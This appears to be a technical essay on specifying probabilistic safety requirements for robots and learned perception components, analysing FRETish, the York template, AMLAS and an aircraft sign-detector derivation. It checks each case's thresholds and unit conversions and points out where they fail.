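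Merging requirements can lose meaning. C05_a requires the robot to listen for speech while it gives audio feedback, and C05_b requires it to stop the feedback when the user speaks. The merged requirement says only that the feedback must stop once the robot detects speech. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this loses the duty to listen. A robot that never detected speech would satisfy the merged requirement, which omits the part that depends on imperfect perception.

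### "Immediately" and "before"

The most common timings are "immediately" (44 requirements) and "before" (38), together 70% of the total. Another 15 requirements use "always" and ten use "within". Only seven mean "eventually", including four with no stated timing, although "eventually" was among the most common timings in the four earlier FRET case studies. A hazard analysis naturally leads to requirements for reacting to danger and for checks before a risky step.

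A typical reaction is S04_a: `Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped`. "Immediately" only means at the same step as the trigger. As Chakraborty and colleagues note, this does not establish that the physical robot responds without delay. The permitted delay depends on the step length, which the requirement does not specify. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second can travel about 5 millimetres in a 10-millisecond step and half a metre in a one-second step.

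"Upon" also weakens this requirement, since the robot may start moving again at the next step even if it still cannot locate the user.

### "A high level of accuracy"

Requirement S07_a says that the robot shall detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". The FRETish version is:

`whenever potential_robot_user_collision Robot shall with probability >= 0.9 immediately satisfy collision_detected`

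FRET translates this into `P>=1[G(potential_robot_user_collision => P>=0.9[collision_detected])]`.

The 0.9 has no effect on this formula, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe it as a bound on how likely the response is. "Immediately" adds no temporal operator, so the inner brackets contain only the response, whose probability in any state is 1 or 0. Mavridou and colleagues placed the probability field before the timing to avoid this problem, but it returns when the timing is "immediately". The formula therefore requires the robot to detect every potential collision immediately, and even a robot that detects 99.99% of them fails.

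For the number to matter, the outcome must still be open when the condition fires. One way to achieve this is to change the condition and the timing:

`upon potential_robot_user_collision Robot shall with probability >= 0.9 at the next timepoint satisfy collision_detected`

If each potential collision leads to a detection one step later with a probability of 0.95, the robot now passes.

Even this version covers only part of what "accuracy" usually means, because it limits missed collisions but not false alarms. A robot that reported a collision at every step would satisfy it. False alarms matter because, as Delgado Bellamy and colleagues point out, an emergency stop could harm someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance. Engineers would need a second requirement to limit false alarms.

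### Where the 0.9 comes from

The 0.9 and the time limits that replaced "timely" (5 ticks in one requirement, 30 seconds in others) are based on the dressing expert's experience in the laboratory. Chakraborty and colleagues do not derive any of these numbers from a tolerable rate of injury, and the hazard analysis did not supply one. They do not explain whether 0.9 describes how well the laboratory robot performed or how well a robot needs to perform. If it describes past performance, meeting it is little evidence that a robot is safe.

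Suppose a robot dresses someone twice a day, and a potential collision arises once in every 20 dressings. That makes about 37 potential collisions a year, and a robot that detects 90% of them will miss three or four. Whether this is acceptable depends on how hard the arm hits and how frail the user is. If the engineers accepted only one missed collision in ten years, the robot would have to detect about 99.7% of potential collisions.

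*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) uses similar round numbers. It models garment snags as a Markov chain whose probabilities the robot updates from sensor data and user feedback. It requires the probability of aborting to be below 0.1 and the probability of completing the dressing to be above 0.9. The paper attributes these requirements to the same hazard analysis, which supports the aims but not the figures.

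The completion bound also has little effect in the published model. After an abort, the model returns to the start and tries again, so it eventually completes the dressing with probability 1, provided each attempt has some chance of success. By hand calculation, one set of values from the paper's appendix gives the first attempt at least an 83% chance of ending in an abort, yet the model still meets the completion requirement. A bound on completing the dressing without an abort would be more informative.

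### Checking for conflicts without the probabilities

FRET's realisability check looks for requirements that no implementation could satisfy together. It does not support probabilities, so it removes the probability field and checks the remaining logical formula. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the check separately on six categories of requirements, such as safety and communication, so it could not find conflicts between categories. Several groups of requirements failed the check because the team had not specified the robot's initial state, and the check timed out on others.

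In the communication category, the check found a conflict between these two requirements (variable names shortened):

- C02_a: `whenever ambiguous | risky the robot shall immediately satisfy confirm`
- S02: `whenever incomplete the robot shall with probability > 0.9 before confirm satisfy several_modalities`

Modalities are ways of communicating, such as speech, gestures or a screen. Suppose the user gives a command at step 1 that is both ambiguous and incomplete:

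| Step | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Command ambiguous | F | T |
| Command incomplete | F | T |
| Value of `confirm` under C02_a | Either | T |
| Value of `confirm` under S02 | Either | F |

C02_a requires confirmation at step 1. In S02, "before" rules out confirmation up to and including the step at which the robot uses several modalities, so S02 could allow confirmation at step 2 at the earliest. Using several modalities at step 0 wouldn't allow confirmation at step 1, because "whenever" applies the requirement again at every step where the command is incomplete. S02 therefore forbids confirmation for as long as the command remains incomplete.

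Removing the 0.9 does not affect this conflict. If the robot confirms at step 1, every possible continuation breaks the "before" part of S02, so the probability of satisfying S02 is 0.

The proposed repair changes C02_a to require several modalities before confirmation. But a robot that never confirmed a command would now satisfy the requirement. Two other requirements from the same hazard, on validating commands and preventing unsafe ones, may cover the gap. Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the check after the change but do not report the outcome. Another way to reconcile this pair would be to use "upon" in S02 and "within 5 ticks" in C02_a. The robot could then use several modalities at one step and confirm at the next.

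The probability in S02 also seems to be in the wrong place. It is attached to the robot's use of a screen as well as speech, which ordinary code can perform every time. The uncertain part is recognising that a command is incomplete, but this is in the condition, where FRETish does not allow a probability.

### Bounds that cannot both hold

Removing the probabilities can also hide a conflict. Suppose one hazard is that the robot traps the user's arm, and another is that frequent stops leave the user stuck halfway into a jacket. Two engineers write these requirements:

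- `upon high_force the robot shall with probability >= 0.9 at the next timepoint satisfy stopped`
- `upon high_force the robot shall with probability <= 0.2 at the next timepoint satisfy stopped`

No robot can satisfy both requirements, because the same event cannot have a probability of at least 0.9 and at most 0.2. Without the probabilities, the two requirements are identical and a robot that always stops satisfies them, so a check of the logical part alone would find no conflict.

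The opposite error is possible too, as the second pair in this table shows:

| Requirements after a high force | With probabilities | Without probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stop with probability ≥ 0.9; stop with probability ≤ 0.2 | Impossible | Possible, by always stopping |
| Stop with probability ≥ 0.5; keep moving with probability ≥ 0.4 | Possible, by stopping 55% of the time | Impossible |

The second pair could make sense if the cause of the force becomes clear one step later. The robot might then stop for a trapped arm, which accounts for 55% of cases, and keep moving for a snagged sleeve.

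Removing an upper bound on a probability is particularly risky. For example, "With probability < 0.1 eventually satisfy abort_task" limits how often the robot gives up, but without the probability it requires the robot to give up eventually.

Lower bounds are safer, because if an implementation satisfies the requirements in every run once their probabilities are removed, it also satisfies any lower bounds on those probabilities. But such an implementation may have to be perfect, for example by detecting every potential collision. S07_a passes the check if potential collisions are an input and detections are an output, because a program can copy the input to the output. A real robot has no direct access to the ground truth, so passing the check does not show that any sensor could detect 90% of potential collisions.

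A general check that includes probabilities may be impossible. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every PCTL formula, whether any probabilistic model satisfies it, even if the only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always". FRETish produces only some PCTL\* formulas, so a checker for FRETish alone might still be feasible. Engineers can also find simple conflicts, like the one about stopping, by comparing the bounds on requirements that share a condition, timing and response.

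Engineers may also need to know whether any controller could meet all the bounds in a given model of the robot and its surroundings. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) presents an algorithm that constructs such controllers for a restricted class of safety requirements. To use it here, engineers would first have to estimate how often users move unexpectedly and how often garments snag.

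## Lane centring on a motorway: a template built for a learned lane detector

The 0.9 in the dressing robot's requirements came from laboratory experience and had no link to a tolerable rate of injury. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make that link for a car, starting with a limit on how often it may leave its lane and working down to the accuracy its learned lane detector needs. They also designed a template for the requirements in between.

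Automated lane centring steers a car along the middle of its lane. A learned detector finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a controller sets the steering angle. The case study assumes a car 1.8 metres wide on a US highway with 3.7-metre lanes. The car travels at a constant 31 metres per second, about 112 km/h, and never overtakes.

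### The EARS sentence and its replacement

The EARS version requires the lane detector to "output the detected lane positions to the lane tracker" when lane markings are visible. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider this insufficient because learned components are probabilistic and depend on data and context. They also object that EARS has no place to specify performance, robustness or the dataset. They add that such a requirement must also state its assumptions, which then become requirements themselves.

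The sentence is weak. A detector that placed every marking two metres too far left would satisfy it, because "the detected lane positions" are whatever the detector outputs. The sentence would be just as weak for a hand-coded detector. An engineer could write "report their positions to within 0.66 metres in 99% of frames" without breaking the EARS pattern, but the pattern doesn't require such numbers.

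The replacement does, with eight slots around the word "shall". The examples here use figures from the case study:

| Slot | What goes in it | Example | Nearest FRETish field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement applies | On a motorway in sunshine, | Scope |
| Condition | Circumstances within that context | when lane markings are visible, | Condition |
| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the output | the lateral error *shall* | Response |
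| Relation | How to compare the metric with the threshold | not exceed | Response |
| Acceptance criterion | The threshold | 0.66 m | Response |
| Input number | The run of inputs to judge | for more than 143 consecutive frames, | Timing |
| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | with a probability of failure below 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Probability |
| Confidence | How often the requirement must hold, or how certain it is | (left for later work) | None |

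The metric is the subject of the sentence, so there is no slot for the component, which both EARS and FRETish require. This causes no trouble in a case study with one learned component, but in a car with a dozen, the writer would have to specify which component "the lateral error" belongs to.

Shahbeigi and colleagues describe their syntax as an extension of FRET's, and they say that neither EARS nor FRET can express probabilistic failure. That was accurate when they presented the work at a conference in October 2025, but FRETish gained its probability field that December. FRETish now has rough equivalents for all eight slots except confidence.

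The confidence slot is also the least settled. Shahbeigi and colleagues define confidence as when the condition must hold, for example "always" or at least 90% of the time, but also say it reflects uncertainty about the requirement, including its probability of failure. The first meaning is a rate and the second is the strength of the evidence. If a writer put 90% in the slot and a reader took it as a rate, the requirement would seem to allow failure a tenth of the time, and the 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup> beside it would mean very little.

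### From lane departures to frames

The requirements form a chain from the car down to the trained model:

| Level | Requirement | Permitted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stay within the safe drivable area | Below 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour |
| Perception | Lateral error above 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames | 4.7 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate from earlier markings for no more than 0.94 seconds | None given |
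| Lane detector | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection | 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup> (inferred) |
| Trained model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 | None given |

A limit of 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour allows one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this by driving would take about 300 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or some 33 billion kilometres at this speed. Engineers therefore have to derive limits for the parts they can test.

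A count of 94 frames in 0.94 seconds implies that the camera takes 100 frames a second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car covers 44 metres. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on either side, so if the controller follows an estimate that is wrong by 0.66 metres, 0.29 metres remain on the nearer side.

FRETish can now express the first perception requirement, given a variable `bad_frames` that counts consecutive frames with an error above 0.66 metres:

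`the perception shall with probability > 0.9999999953 for 360000 ticks satisfy bad_frames <= 143`

An hour contains 360,000 frames, and the bound is 1 minus 4.7 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. To write the requirement this way, the engineer must decide that the probability applies to a whole hour. The York template has no separate place for that decision, which causes difficulty in the derivation.

### Gaps in detection

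When the detector reports no marking, the tracker has to extrapolate from earlier ones, whether the detector missed a marking or the road had none. Both cases count towards the 94-frame limit, so worn paint could breach it however good the detector was. Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude from this limit that the share of frames without a detection must not exceed 0.798.

They do not show the calculation, but 0.798<sup>94</sup> is about 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, the same figure they use as a limit for the detector elsewhere. The 0.798 therefore comes from treating each frame as an independent trial. On that assumption, a detector could report nothing in almost four frames out of five and still hardly ever do so for 94 frames in a row.

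But errors in neighbouring frames usually occur together. To see how much this matters, take two detectors with a recall of 0.910, on a road where every frame contains a marking:

- The first misses 9% of frames independently. The chance of 94 misses in a row is around 10<sup>-98</sup>.
- The second also misses 9% of frames, but in bursts. Each burst has a 2% chance of ending at every frame, so bursts last half a second on average and there are about 650 an hour. Some 15% of them reach 94 frames, which makes about 100 overlong gaps an hour.

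Both detectors get the same recall on a labelled dataset, so recall can't replace the 94-frame limit. A gap longer than the limit wouldn't always take the car out of its lane, since the tracker's extrapolation may stay accurate for longer on a straight road.

The units also don't match. The 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup> is the chance that a particular run of 94 frames contains no detection, whereas the limits higher up the chain are per hour, and such a run could begin at any of 360,000 frames in an hour. With independent frames and a non-detection rate of 0.798, there would be about one overlong gap every 22,000 hours, which is about 4,500 times more often than the car is allowed to leave its lane.

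A requirement on the length of gaps would avoid both problems. Testers could record continuous drives, count the gaps of each length, and see how quickly the count falls as the gaps get longer. The York template can express such a requirement with "number of undetected frames in a row" as the metric. The derivation assumes independence only when it converts a limit on gap length into a rate per frame.

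### An accuracy of 0.973, then 0.889

Shahbeigi and colleagues allow for correlated errors when they set the accuracy requirement. They distinguish systematic failures, such as those caused by a gap in the training data, from semi-systematic ones, which persist because successive inputs are alike. A systematic failure can recur with certainty until someone fixes it, so they require developers to eliminate it. For semi-systematic failures, they assume that the probability of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and they require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. They report that the initial failure rate P must be below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973.

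They leave the full derivations to later work and do not print the equation. This one reproduces their figure:

P × 1.05P × 1.05<sup>2</sup>P × … × 1.05<sup>142</sup>P = 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup>

Each factor would be the probability that the error continues for one more frame. With P at 0.027, however, the factors exceed 1 from the 76th onwards, and the last is about 27. A probability can't exceed 1, so if the 0.027 came from this equation, it has no clear meaning.

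The answer depends heavily on how errors persist. Each row below applies the same limit of 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup> to one run of 143 frames:

| Assumption | Highest error rate per frame | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| The chance of an error grows by 5% per frame and stops at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| The chance of an error grows by 5% per frame without limit | 0.027 | 0.973 |
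| An error, once begun, always lasts for all 143 frames | 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 0.9999999994 |

Shahbeigi and colleagues call their growth model conservative but give no measurements to support the factor of 1.05. Without data on how long a real detector's errors last, we have no basis for choosing one accuracy in the last column over another.

The paper finally adopts an accuracy requirement of 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors as 0.973. The reason given is that the calculated figure was balanced against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". That could justify a lower number, because a tracker can smooth over a brief error, and a map or a second sensor can contradict a false marking. But the paper does not name the mitigations, estimate how much risk each one removes, or give a calculation that ends at 0.889, so the reason is insufficient. The traceability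 table links the accuracy requirement to a justification, but that justification does not show where the number came from.

A further rule is hard to reconcile with any such threshold. Any reproducible failure in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and the developers must repeat the safety process. Every error that a frozen network makes on a stored image is reproducible, so the rule, taken literally, allows no errors in validation, while the accuracy requirement allows 11%. Shahbeigi and colleagues probably mean failures that recur under some recognisable condition, such as wet concrete, but the rule would have to define these.

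### Recall, precision and metres

The recall and precision thresholds come from a search for combinations of errors in which at most 0.798 of frames have no detection and at most 0.027 have an error of either kind. The search uses the original limit of 0.027, not the relaxed limit of 0.111 in the accuracy requirement.

The thresholds do not enforce the 0.027 limit. If every frame contains a marking, a detector that just meets both (recall 0.910, precision 0.995) is wrong in about 9.4% of frames. It would stay within 2.7% only if fewer than about 29% of frames contained a marking, which is an odd assumption for a motorway. The two thresholds allow errors in at most 9.4% of frames, whatever the mix, so a detector that meets them has an accuracy of at least 0.906. This makes the separate accuracy requirement of 0.889 redundant.

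Precision also counts all false markings equally, although Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that some are more dangerous than others. A false marking farther out than the real one is less serious than one closer in, which can pull the estimated centre sideways. They say the hazard of each error should influence the thresholds, but the published precision figure is not weighted by hazard.

Another requirement covers how accurately the detector places the markings it finds. The average mean squared error must be less than 0.66 metres, but a mean squared error averages squared distances, so its unit is square metres. If the intended bound is 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows. If the typical error is meant to stay below 0.66 metres, the bound should be 0.66<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.44 square metres.

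Even the corrected bound limits only an average, while the perception requirement limits how long a large error lasts. Suppose the detector is wrong by 0.1 metres in 90% of frames and by 2 metres in the rest. Its mean squared error is 0.41 square metres, so it passes. If the large errors come in runs of two seconds, each run breaks the 143-frame limit. A template could catch the mistake in units if its metric slot carried a unit and a tool compared that unit with the threshold's, but a person would have to notice the problem with using an average.

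### Partial operational domains

These thresholds apply at first to only one subset of the ODD, which Shahbeigi and colleagues call a partial operational domain (POD). In their example, POD<sub>0</sub> has sunny weather. The engineers then change one or more attributes at a time, such as sun to rain, and set performance requirements for each new domain. They continue until the domains together cover everything in the ODD that affects the detector. Ambient temperature may not matter to a lane detector, so they can leave it out if they record the decision.

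In this scheme, a detector is robust if it meets its performance requirements in every partial domain, so robustness has no separate metric. Unlike a single rate for the whole ODD, this test does not depend on how common each condition is. If the detector's recall is above 0.910 in each domain, its overall recall is above 0.910 for any mix of them. The same is true of accuracy and precision, because each overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the separate domains.

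The method needs many domains, or a good argument for leaving some out. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists six features for a road-sign detector. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs have three each. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some are impossible. Hawkins asks for data on every viable combination and fills gaps with synthetic images, including some that use simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare.

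Merging the domains can make untested combinations look covered. Suppose one domain has sunshine and fresh markings, and another has rain and worn markings. The merged description lists both kinds of weather and both kinds of marking, so it seems to include rain on fresh markings, which neither domain covered. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the specification of partial domains to later work, which will need merging rules that prevent this.

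Splitting the ODD also addresses only some correlated errors. A drive through rain lasts many minutes, so a separate domain for rain keeps its errors from being averaged out. A bridge's shadow lasts a second or less and would probably remain in a larger domain. A detector can meet its accuracy target in every domain even if a few darker pixels change its output by metres, so partial domains do not replace a requirement for local robustness.

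### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

The template comes from the University of York, whose researchers also developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). AMLAS is a six-stage process for building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. The first stage allocates safety requirements to the learned component without reference to machine learning. The second turns them into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and checks by expert review or simulation that these still serve the original purpose. Later stages cover data, training, verification and deployment.

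AMLAS determines which requirements engineers need, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found that it gives no detailed guidance on how to structure them or demonstrate their traceability. The lane-centring template is an attempt to fill that gap. It departs from AMLAS by combining performance and robustness requirements in its partial domains, where AMLAS keeps them separate. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe their case study as the first detailed one of its kind, although the earlier *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* also set out to derive requirements for a learned component from a car's safety requirements.

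Carmakers can also refer to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in series-production vehicles. According to Hawkins, it requires engineers to trace each AI safety requirement to a requirement allocated to the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of the system's failures. They must also justify the refined requirements and report any part of the input space where the system does not meet them. A justification for 0.889 would have to meet this standard. The lane-centring case provides the required link in form, but the reasoning behind it is too weak to support the number.

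Hawkins uses a stop-sign detector as the example throughout the document. The vehicle analysis requires the detector to find a sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, rarely report a sign that is not there, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with a single threshold, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines precision, recall and how well the predicted box around a sign overlaps the true one. A composite score is convenient for comparing models, but engineers then have to show that every model above the threshold also meets the three original limits, because a model could improve on one and get worse on another. Hawkins acknowledges that the threshold needs this justification but does not supply the calculation.

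The 95% requirement has the same weakness as recall in the lane-centring case. When counted over all frames from all approaches, it would accept a detector that sees 19 signs in every frame and never sees the 20th, so the car would drive through the junction with the missed sign. Hawkins starts with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which reflects the danger more closely, but loses this advantage when the requirement changes to a share of frames.

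The wording of the false alarm requirement is also ambiguous. Where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins means that the detector must stay silent with a probability above 99%, but the sentence could equally forbid only a false alarm rate above 99%, which would accept a detector that reports nonexistent signs in nine frames out of ten. Paterson and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring the probability of a false detection to be below 1% in each frame. The York template and FRETish both have a separate slot for the probability, but the York slot takes a probability of failure and the FRETish slot takes a probability of success. An engineer who copied a number from one to the other would reverse the requirement.

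Neither AMLAS nor ISO's work is finished. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to components that choose actions. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October it registered projects for two parts of a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and concepts, and Part 2 covers general requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists two technical reports that began in June, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. The report on metrics may be more useful for requirement templates, because the weak points of the lane-centring chain are mostly in its metrics.

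### What practitioners report

People who build such systems describe the same difficulties. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. Nine in ten discussed how to break requirements down into smaller ones. One described a chain much like York's, starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing that limit among the parts of the system. Another thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements, and expected to start with a rough set and refine it through testing.

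Numerical requirements were a particular problem. One participant asked whether recognising 99% of objects was good enough, and whether a recall of 100% would make up for a precision of 50%. Others said that clients had sent precise accuracy requirements that were impossible to meet with the data supplied. A template with slots for metrics and thresholds would have made these requirements neater without making them easier to meet.

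Practitioners also said they need to detect when a car leaves its ODD. The York template's context slot makes this more important, because a limit that holds only in sunshine and light rain protects a car only if something detects heavy rain. Hawkins has the image pre-processing reject pictures that are too dark or noisy, which can trigger a fallback to a safe state. That check would need a separate requirement with its own error rates.

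In *Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems*, Jakobsson and Rohacova (2024) interviewed ten people from a carmaker, its suppliers and research. Several found the step from a model's accuracy to its data and annotations harder than the steps above it. The lane-centring case stops just before that step and leaves dataset requirements for later. The study also found that the lack of an industry standard for such requirements complicates work between companies. A common template might help. So far the only evidence for the York template is its designers' case study, and no carmaker or supplier has reported a trial.

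## Aircraft emergency braking: where the required error rate comes from

The lane-centring case began with an hourly limit and ended with an accuracy of 0.889, which no published calculation supports. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives the error rate for an aircraft's learned sign detector and shows the main steps, so readers can check the numbers.

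### Missed signs and false alerts

The emergency braking system watches for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The signs keep aircraft out of places such as one-way taxiways and intersecting roads. Pai adapted the system from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues. It works in four steps:

1. A camera films the view ahead, and ordinary software turns the video into images.
2. A neural network examines each image and reports whether it contains a sign.
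3. A fixed rule looks at the network's answers for 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections, in any order.
4. After a confirmation, a controller alerts the crew.

The figure of 12 images depends on how far the aircraft travels before it can stop. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, it covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. The system must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Twelve images in that time is roughly ten per second.

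If the network misses a sign, the crew get no alert and may enter the prohibited area. If it reports a sign that isn't there, the false alert could distract them or lead them to ignore later alerts. The system can also brake by itself, so a false detection could stop an aircraft abruptly in front of others. Pai analyses only the alert.

The 2024 study treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai corrects this, because an alert can also be missing when every part of the system is working but the network fails to recognise the sign. Pai's calculation covers only missed signs and assumes that nothing in view resembles one. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the resulting requirements too optimistic.

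### From flight hours to signs

Aircraft engineers start with a quantitative safety objective, an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event. The limit depends on how severe the event is. A failed alert counts as "minor" because the crew should see the sign for themselves. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A minor failure may occur at most 10<sup>-3</sup> times per flight hour.
2. The safety assessment allots 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per flight to signs that the learned component misses. An average flight lasts four hours, so this is 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour, a tenth of the total. Other causes, such as hardware faults, share the same total.
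3. An average flight passes two signs, so each sign gets half of the allotment, or 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>.

Pai describes the final figure as a limit "per flight" or "per taxi operation", but after the division it is a limit per sign. An engineer who applied the figure to a whole taxi operation with two signs would allow each sign only 10<sup>-4</sup>.

### From signs to images

To find the limit for a single image, Pai treats the 12 images as independent trials, each with the same probability *p* of a miss. The component fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in seven or more images:

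P(missed sign) = the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *i*</sup>

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The sum equals 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> when *p* is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the probability of missing a sign to about 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

Engineers can tolerate more misses per image if they lower the number of detections needed for a confirmation, but this makes false alerts more likely. The figures here are hand calculations with the same formula. The last column assumes that the network reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none:

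| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image | Chance of a false confirmation in 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.43% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.005% |

Ten minutes of taxiing contain about 500 sets of 12 images, so even at 0.05% per set, roughly one taxi run in four would produce a false alert. The network therefore needs a separate and much stricter limit on false detections.

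The 2024 study used a less exact formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five detections. According to the sum above, a detector with that miss rate and threshold would miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, twice the limit.

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that the requirements still meet the safety objective "by construction" as long as testers verify them with realistic sequences. This is not true of the requirements per image. As with Hawkins's requirement for stop signs, a detector could meet the limit of 0.1 while always missing the same tenth of the signs, which is 500 times as often as the objective allows. Because the limit per image is derived by assuming independence, a safety objective 100 times stricter would only halve it, from 0.124 to about 0.06. The aircraft's safety therefore depends on testing the limit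 per sign directly.

### From the true rate to a test set

Nobody can measure the network's true miss rate, only its rate on a sample of images. Pai requires the true rate to be at most 0.124 and the measured rate to be at most 0.1, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images the sample needs:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two rates, and δ limits the chance that the gap is larger. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ at 0.001, which requires 26,393 independent images. This number is pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors. Pai also suggests a normal approximation, which would need about 7,000 images.

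The choice of δ is questionable. Pai makes it proportional to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but δ measures the strength of the evidence and the objective is a failure rate, so matching them needs a separate justification.

### The targets as template sentences

Pai words ten requirements, but eight of them form pairs that express the same limit in two ways, such as a miss rate of at most 0.1 and a hit rate of at least 0.9. The main targets fit the templates like this:

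| Target | Template | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Per sign | FRETish | `upon sign_in_range the component shall with probability > 0.9998 within 11 ticks satisfy sign_confirmed` |
| Confirmation rule | FRETish | `the component shall always satisfy detections >= 6 => sign_confirmed` |
| Per image | EARS | While a No Entry sign is in range, the detector shall miss it in at most 10% of images. |
| In testing | EARS | The detector shall have a recall of at least 0.9 on the test set. |

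The deadline is 11 ticks because FRETish also counts the step at which the sign comes into range, so the deadline covers 12 images. A FRETish bound after "upon" applies to each trigger separately, so the probability has the right meaning. The confirmation rule needs no probability because ordinary code carries it out.

Writing the rule in FRETish would also have exposed a mistake in Pai's formulas. The English version requires the component to confirm when there are at least six detections and to reject when there are at least seven misses. The formulas refer to the two thresholds, which are constants, instead of the numbers of detections and misses. Taken literally, they require the component to both confirm and reject every set of images, and FRET's realisability check would report this conflict.

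Another requirement limits the "tolerable miss ratio" to 0.187, which Pai calculates by adding one standard deviation to the mean number of misses and dividing the sum by 12. The requirement doesn't specify which images the ratio covers. If the limit applies to every set of 12 images, it allows two misses per set. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and independent errors would then violate the limit in 11% of sets, although the confirmation rule accepts up to six misses. If the limit applies to the average over many sets, it is looser than the 0.1 already required.

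### Per image, per encounter, per hour

Every bound on a probability needs a denominator, and converting from one denominator to another requires more information, such as how often encounters occur. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.001 per encounter, and a vehicle encounters one obstacle every 10,000 hours. The detector then misses, on average, 0.001 × 1/10,000 = 10<sup>-7</sup> obstacles per hour. If encounters are ten times as common, the hourly rate is ten times as high, even though the detector has not changed.

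The braking system needs three conversions:

| Limit | Denominator | What the conversion to the next row requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Image | The confirmation rule, and how misses cluster |
| 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | Sign | Two signs per flight |
| 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | Flight | Four hours per flight |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | Flight hour | |

On a short-haul route with one-hour flights and the same two signs, a detector that just met the per-sign limit would miss 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> signs per hour, four times its hourly allotment. The averages of two signs and four hours per flight are therefore part of the requirement, but neither EARS nor FRETish has a slot for them.

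### What failure-free tests can show

The 299 failure-free taxi runs needed to show a rate of 99% come from the probability of passing *n* independent trials in a row, which is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> for a failure probability *p*. When *p* is small, this is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. With 95% confidence, *n* trials without a failure therefore put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on *p*.

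By this rule, demonstrating a success rate of 0.9999 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 47,000. Demonstrating that the braking system meets its limit per sign takes 15,000 failure-free encounters, or about 7,500 flights, which a fleet could collect. For failures that could destroy a large aircraft, the usual limit is about 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour, which would take 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need more than 340 years to log those hours.

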